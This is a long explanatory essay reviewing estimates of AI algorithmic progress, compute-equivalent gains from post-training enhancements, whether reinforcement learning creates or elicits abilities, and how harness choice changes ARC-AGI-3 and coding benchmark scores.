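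The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs of the same compute, but stays at 2x when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

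The size of the effect at modern scales is much less certain. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP, a million times further, gives a gain of over 20,000x. Over that distance, a small error in the slope of either line makes a large difference to the result. The revised version extends the lines only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and gives a gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in this gain. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction made after Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

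In principle, a good statistical fit should avoid this error, as a reader of a later essay on the subject argued. If the data include models of equal compute from different years, and the later ones are no better, the fit will show no progress. But in the actual data the later models are mostly also the larger ones, so there are few such comparisons to fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the same k at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption.

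### Laboratories differ in skill

The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) works out how this assumption affects the result. The fit estimates β, the benefit of more training data, and β_year, the benefit of a later release date. The estimated rate of progress is β_year divided by β.

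If the laboratories with the most data are also the most skilled, some of the effect of their skill will be counted as an effect of data, making β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. But the fitted β is only about 0.04, which seems too small compared with experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a value that is too small makes progress look too fast, by a factor of about nine on Whitfill's first estimate. This factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so correcting for it would turn 3x a year into roughly 1.13x. Ho, whose paper is the one in question, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

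The model families in the December 2025 study partly solve this problem, because the models in each family come from one developer and share a training recipe. But k then depends on twelve models from a single company. Mertens and colleagues instead estimate a separate advantage for each developer. They find that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

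The 26-fold gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek reflects more than algorithms, because Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets and the use of stronger "teacher" models as part of a developer's advantage. Microsoft is known for Phi, a series of small models trained largely on synthetic text. Even within one company, after allowing for compute and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41x as efficient as those at the 10th. Including a term for each developer therefore removes only some of the differences that worry Whitfill.

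### How much of the gain is better data?

Ho thinks most of the improvement in training efficiency comes from data, and says the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument for this. Developers trained early language models on web pages with little selection. They now filter those pages, use other models to write practice material, and pay experts to produce examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

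Millidge argues mostly from experience in the field, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea experimentally. They chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each of several years from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

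Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han regard the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But fully independent savings would multiply to about 44x, and the newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or only 15x over the whole period. The gains from better data and better recipes therefore seem to overlap in part, at least at this scale.

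The experiment may also exaggerate the value of data for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from having the junk removed, whereas a large model can absorb nearly everything. A large model also needs far more text than strict filtering leaves. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. However, the experiment could also understate the value of data, because Patel and Han left out expert-written and synthetic data, which are much of what developers now pay for.

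Better data explains some estimates less well than others. The 2024 study measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and training on better data helps with that less than it helps with exam questions. Millidge's explanation is more plausible for studies based on benchmarks, but Ho notes that some researchers using benchmarks tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

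According to Ho, capabilities rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data fits this observation because it can improve a run of the same size, whereas algorithms whose advantage grows with scale do not fit it because they need larger runs to deliver that advantage.

### Five kinds of progress, and a model 600 times cheaper

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), argues that the single figure mixes five things:

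- Better core learning methods, such as network designs. He guesses these have brought less than 10x since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data.
- Techniques that let a model take in much longer texts. He thinks these very important but has no number for them.
- Software that gets more work out of a particular set of chips.
- Better data, including distillation.
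- Changes that make a model more useful in ways he would not measure as efficiency, such as training it to reason at length.

The third kind is easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%. This makes training 1.5x faster, and they may well report it as an efficiency gain. But an outsider who estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the usual 60% has already counted that gain as compute.

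Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflated a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better algorithms bring a gain of perhaps 4x a year. Over seven years that would be about 16,000x. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current pace and had cited a much lower one, 1.68x a year, for 2020. Byrnes accepts the correction but still doubts the 4x figure. He also says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows as much about it as almost anyone.

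He checks his view against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73, so the price has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

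600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

| Factor | Source of the saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | Cheaper hardware | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more computing per dollar each year, over seven years |
| 5x | Better learning methods | Byrnes's guess, within his limit of 10x |
| 2.5x | Software tuned to the chips | Guess |
| 8x | Better data | Guess, based on the care taken over nanochat's training text |

Only the first factor is based on a measured trend, and that trend is an industry average, not a comparison of these particular chips. Byrnes says the split "might be" right and that he did not check it in detail. The 2.5x is especially open to doubt because, as one commenter observed, GPT-2 ran on TPUs, which already made good use of their theoretical speed.

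The example still shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on the definition used. The headline fall of 600x is about 2.5x a year. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves 100x, or 1.9x a year. Faster software on the same chips does not reduce the number of calculations, so the usual definition of training efficiency excludes it too. That leaves 40x, or about 1.7x a year, close to the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured. The agreement is weak support at best, since 40x is the product of two guesses and both results concern models far smaller than today's best.

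### What the estimates miss about post-training

None of these numbers properly measures post-training, which has become one of the main ways developers improve their models. The 2024 study excluded it. The later studies score finished models, so they include some of its benefits, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend. A study that counts the benefits of post-training but misses part of the compute makes the model look more efficient than it is.

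Training compute also stops being a fair measure of cost when post-training teaches a model to reason at length. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about 10x more pretraining compute. But those models also use more compute per answer, so an older model and a reasoning model with the same score cost different amounts to use, regardless of what their training runs cost.

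Researchers also disagree about whether to count such gains as efficiency. Byrnes excludes them because they let models do things that earlier training methods did not aim at. A commenter replied that if a small model with this training matches a larger one without it, the saving is as real as any other. The commenter is right under the standard picture's definition, but also acknowledges that reinforcement learning needs tasks to practise on, so its gains come from the algorithm and the data together, and nobody can say which contributed more.

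The main estimate Ho knows of for post-training alone is 3x a year. It comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no estimate of training efficiency more recent than Ho's essay. In October 2026, Tadepalli found that published estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. In his model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute or more researchers, uncertainty about this rate mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

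## How much can a trained model be improved without retraining it?

After pretraining, a developer or an outside firm can get better results from a model with a different prompt, a new tool, a better harness or some fine-tuning. These gains are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring them in training compute. If a technique improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would have, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

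Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for any improvement that comes after pretraining. The term is wider than post-training, because many of these techniques leave the weights as they are. They distinguish five types:

- Tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, which a model usually learns to use through fine-tuning.
- Prompting, such as showing the model a few solved examples or asking it to reason step by step (a "chain of thought").
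- Scaffolding, meaning a harness that divides up a task, stores notes and passes information between copies of the model.
- Choosing among solutions, in which the model produces many answers and the system submits the best or the most common one.
- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, such as carefully cleaned scientific papers or a stronger model's explanations.

The calculation has four steps:

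1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p, on a benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again. Call the new result p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is exact only if C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach those scores, which requires the best balance of model size and data. The third step is the difficult one because the larger model usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement had beaten a bigger model without it. They ran no experiments of their own.

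### Toolformer against GPT-3

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its developers started from GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 260 million tokens in total. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, this took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

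GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The ratio is

(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

Toolformer nevertheless scored higher than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. If the two had tied, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 20. Because Toolformer scored higher, a model without tools would have needed more compute than GPT-3 to match it, so Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 20. They can't say how much more because they had no larger model to compare. On question answering, they compared Toolformer with the 66-billion-parameter OPT instead and found a gain of more than 7. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, although it had a translation tool.

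Even the lower bound is uncertain, because it assumes that GPT-J would have performed like GPT-3 if trained with 20 times the compute. The two models had different designs and training data, and GPT-3 predates the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training data. The same compute, used more effectively, might have produced a model that matched Toolformer, in which case the true gain would be less than a factor of 20.

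### Gains and costs

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure improved a model as much as training it with more than 5 times the compute would have, and for some the figure was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference compute |
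|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| LATS, a coding agent | Over 10 on one coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| Verifier that picks one of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
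| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, comes from multiplying 30 by 130. Fine-tuning on good examples raised human judges' preference for the model's answers more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and reinforcement learning then raised it more than a further 130-fold increase would have. But OpenAI had trained the model to win this kind of human approval, so the test favoured it. On most standard language benchmarks, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3.

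LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a harness that lets a model write code, test it, reflect on what went wrong and explore alternatives. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but by outside estimates GPT-4 used about ten times as much as GPT-3.5.

Davidson and colleagues calculated that LATS uses 80x as much inference, because its search makes five attempts at each of eight levels and calls the model twice per attempt. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, later learned from the developers of LATS that the right figure was about 168x. Lifland and colleagues also collected four published scores for GPT-4 on HumanEval: 67, 80, 82 and 87. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9, so whether it beat GPT-4 depends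 on which GPT-4 score is used.

How much the extra inference matters depends on the user. Someone who needs one working program can easily afford 168 calls to a model, but a company that serves millions of customers can't afford that many for each of them. The table also leaves out human labour. One of the least compute-intensive techniques in the survey, at 0.001% of training compute, needed 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

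### Weaknesses of the measure

A gain of 20 does not make Toolformer as useful as a model trained with 20 times the compute, because a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while more pretraining helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues say this, and present the measure as a rough guide to the size of an effect on a particular benchmark.

A high gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for that benchmark, so matching even a few extra points would take a large amount of it. Davidson and colleagues estimated the effect of fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text by fitting a line to the scores of PaLM, a Google model, at several sizes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the line implied a gain of 1,700. When the model also answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, the implied gain was 1.2 million. They considered some of these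 numbers implausible and used more cautious lower bounds in their main table.

The result also depends on the family of models. With PaLM, chain of thought produced a gain of about 9 on several benchmarks. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for Anthropic's models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easy to outperform, and the benchmarks used for Anthropic's models were less mathematical. On an eighth benchmark, Anthropic's larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless value of 0.05.

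Most of the estimates come from papers that introduced the technique being measured. Researchers had reason to choose benchmarks on which their own technique did well, and to compare it with extra training when the comparison favored it. The estimates therefore probably overstate the typical gain.

Some of the most important enhancements can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, because no amount of it would let a model browse the web or operate laboratory equipment on its own. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one harness with another instead, as researchers now do.

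### Adding up the gains

The gains from giving a model a browser, a better prompt and a verifier might multiply. Davidson and colleagues doubted this, because multiplying the gains from just a few techniques would give absurdly large totals, but they had too little data to test it.

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to add up these gains for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI. They wanted to know how dangerous a published or stolen model might become as other people improved the software around it. They first reduced each gain to a guess for an "average task". For example, they cut the gain for the web-browsing model WebGPT from over 220 on one question-answering benchmark to 8. Their totals as of late 2023 were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for choosing among solutions and 169 for data.

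Multiplying these five numbers gives about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues instead ranked them from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

Here C₀ is the largest of the five and M is a number between 0 and 1. They set M to 0.6, a choice they call arbitrary, and the formula gives about 45,000. They also considered 0.3 and 0.8 defensible. Those values give about 1,200 and about 2.4 million, so the total could be wrong by a factor of dozens in either direction even if every other guess were right.

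Some of the growth in their totals over time also came from using more compute for each answer. They meant to include only enhancements that use at most 100 times the original inference compute, but they included LATS, which exceeds that limit.

Their trend of about 10x a year therefore deserves little confidence. Lifland came back to it in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) and advised readers to take it "very lightly". The 2024 forecast itself recommends that later work track raw performance instead.

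Lifland and colleagues expected a limit to how much a model can be improved without retraining. They suggest that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Scher points out that hardly anyone tests where that limit is for a given model, because developers replace their best models every few months and researchers have little reason to keep working on the old ones.

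### Elicited or created?

A ceiling like this makes sense if enhancements mostly draw out what a model can already do. InstructGPT is a good example. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, and one plausible continuation of a question is a list of further questions. A larger model may continue the text more fluently without being much more helpful. Fine-tuning with 0.31% of the compute can change this behavior, but it is unlikely to have taught the model as much as a 3,900-fold larger training run would. The comparison with prompting supports this reading, because a suitable prompt improved the original GPT-3's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did, without changing any weights.

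*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning, and concludes that post-training can never elicit an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining. As worded, the claim is true by definition, since eliciting an ability means drawing out one that is already there. The small number of examples doesn't settle whether post-training can also create an ability, because people sometimes learn a new method from one worked example.

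Researchers usually test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises only from 92% to almost 100%. If the model had no chance of solving the problem before training, more attempts would not have helped, and any success after training reflects a new ability.

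A model can be capable of solving many more problems than it solves at the first attempt. According to data in the SaferAI forecast, one of OpenAI's early coding models solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, 74.9% within ten attempts and 92.1% within a hundred. A technique called CodeT raised the score for a single submission to 65.8%, entirely by selecting better programs from those the model could already write. In CodeT, the model writes its own tests, which are then used to choose among its programs.

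*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Training had apparently made common solutions more likely and some rare ones harder to find.

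Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, and it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, often produced models that solved problems their originals could not.

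Smaller tests since then have mostly had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November report by practitioners, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result, but acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that it did not test more promising methods.

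A second approach is to try to match the trained model without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that uses extra inference compute to find answers to which the original model assigns high probability. The procedure nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kind of task used in training, and sometimes did better on other tasks. If sampling gets the same answers from unchanged weights, the original model must already have had the ability, at least for those tasks.

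However, there is a reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to perform poorly on this test. A problem that the model never solves earns no reward, so the model learns nothing from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model needs outside help before it can learn from such problems. One solution is to start with problems the model can sometimes solve and make them gradually harder. *h1* (2025) did this by joining simple mathematics problems into increasingly long chains. The trained model did much better than the original on chains longer than any it had practised, even when both had 128 attempts.

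*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer case. In an artificial setting where the researchers could inspect every step, the pretrained model could not practically solve the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16. Results on ordinary mathematics are weaker. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark of problems that the original models failed in 1,024 attempts, and reinforcement learning enabled them to solve only a modest share.

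Reinforcement learning can create new abilities, but in published experiments on ordinary mathematics it has mostly brought out abilities the model already had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, concludes that the result depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. The published experiments used small open models and far less training than the largest laboratories can afford, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems.

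The distinction is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, so calling an ability "elicited" means little without stating the number of attempts. It also matters whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can find the one working program in a thousand, but one correct diagnosis among a thousand doesn't help a patient who can't tell which it is.

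### When post-training stopped being cheap

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the 2023 survey's main finding, that enhancements usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining and improve a model about as much as five times more pretraining would. It suggested that policy might need to anticipate such gains. By then, laboratories had begun to spend much more on post-training.

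The balance of compute between pretraining and post-training began to change around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. In its rough example, a laboratory that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training's share of the total cost would rise from 1% to 9% without any increase in spending on it.

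Laboratories then spent more on this kind of post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase the compute for it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the budget.

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from a later model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's blog, reports that Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than the original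 pretraining. If that is right, the change was at least three times the European Commission's threshold for treating a modified model as a new one. InstructGPT's was about a hundredth of it. Both fit the 2023 definition of a post-training enhancement, but only InstructGPT used little compute. New prompts and harnesses need no training compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains how Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 10x from reasoning models. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The result was about 9x on a test of graduate-level science questions and ranged from 1x to 100x across the models and benchmarks they examined.

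Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On that assumption, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be roughly 3x from each, multiplied together. But even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain attributed to training may come from longer answers.

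Reasoning improved results on about nine in ten of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, a broader gain than most in the 2023 survey. It helped most in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

It is uncertain whether much larger reinforcement learning runs will bring similar gains. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that they mainly teach models to make use of longer answers, which cost more each time the model is used. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, he estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

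## How much does a test score change when only the software around the model changes?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a harness more easily than that of a new training method, because they can run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores. In published comparisons, some differences are too small to detect, while others reach about 80 percentage points. The largest come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the harness determines how much the model remembers from one move to the next.

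### What the model remembers between moves

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the games in ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar. Each game takes place on a grid and comes without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what the official harness kept when GPT-5.6 Sol played these games. The model could see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but the harness discarded the private reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and in a long game it could no longer see what it had tried at the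 start.

OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness deletes the oldest part. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each action. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It gives figures only for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

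ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar test from September 2026, this time run by the benchmark's own developers on OpenAI's next model. They used two harnesses:

- The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning.
- The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

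The games came from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish and sends only to companies that agree not to keep the data.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
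| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, including public games, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

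The 61.5-point rise in the bottom row is puzzling, because a model that does no private reasoning has none to retain. Either compaction accounts for most of that gain, or the model still reasons a little at this setting, or the harnesses differ in some other way that matters. The drop to 17.5% at low effort is also odd. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance may have affected individual rows, but it could hardly explain a gap of at least 35 points in all six.

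### From 7.8% to 99.9%

When OpenAI launched Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard harness and Astra in the Provider Adapter, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra's score in the Standard harness allows us to split the increase:

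99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

About 55 of the 92 points (60%) are a like-for-like difference between the two models. The other 37 (40%) come from changing the harness and, to a small extent, from comparing maximum effort with high effort.

The split would be different if Sol had switched harness first. ARC Prize's article gives no Provider Adapter score for Sol, but if Sol had gained the same 25 points on the Semi-Private games as it did on the public ones, it would have reached about 33%. The new model would then account for 67 points and the harness for 25. This is a rough guess, because the two sets of games differ in difficulty.

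Part of the like-for-like gain may come from better note-taking rather than better reasoning. The Standard harness discards memory that a model can partly replace by taking good notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next.

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four newer models above 97%, including GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, leaving little room for higher scores. Anyone who compares these scores with Astra's needs to know which harness produced them.

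### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize originally tested models only without custom harnesses because, The Decoder reported, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built software for the task. A test with Duke University supported this choice. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

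ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness. It argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, that a truly general AI should need nothing more, and that a shared interface makes models from different companies comparable.

OpenAI replies that a generic harness can put a model at a disadvantage. The company trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes that reasoning measures the model under conditions its customers rarely encounter. It recommends testing models with the same settings as its products. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results confirm that these settings affect scores.

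The Duke test is weak evidence against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any game. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet apparently accepts this distinction. According to the website Noqta, he would ban harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allow general-purpose settings available to every customer.

Critics object that not everyone has the same access. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and says rival developers cannot use it, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both accounts can be true if the critics mean rival laboratories. Any customer can turn on the features for an OpenAI model, but another laboratory would need its own equivalent for its own model. Comparing Provider Adapter scores therefore partly compares the companies' memory software.

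The Standard harness is the fairer way to measure how much better Astra is than Sol, because both models played under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a finished product. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

### Harnesses that let the model write code

Some harnesses go further and let the model write and run programs. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one of these, called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

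*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, claims a far larger effect. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in a harness that draws on PRO-LONG, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The harness saves the current board in a file and logs every move. Opus 5 can search the log, write scripts to test its ideas, and then submit a list of moves.

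The two scores probably come from different games. Strands' agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", the number in the public set, whereas ARC Prize uses the Semi-Private set for its official scores. Developers can study the public games without limit while they improve a harness. Strands published its code but mentions no check by ARC Prize, and the November 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* does not list the result. The 99.95% is therefore a vendor's claim about public games, and the gap between it and 30.16% does not cleanly measure what the harness added.

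The claim is plausible, however. Three other developers on the community leaderboard report scores of 99% to 100% on the public games, at costs from $400 to $2,986, though ARC Prize says it cannot verify these self-reported scores. In at least two of their systems, the model writes a program that imitates the game and uses it to plan. The same list includes a harness called OpenClaw, which has memory and can run code but scored only 5.2%. Entries can use different models, so the gap between 5.2% and 100% can't be attributed to the harness alone.

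### Coding harnesses that barely change the score

Claude Code and Codex might outperform a researcher's simple harness because their developers have put a great deal of work into these commercial products. In February 2026, METR checked whether leaving them out had made its time horizons too low. It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. It had tested GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out the best one. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

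METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. This method repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the comparison for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favours Triframe, if anything, but METR did not find the difference statistically significant.

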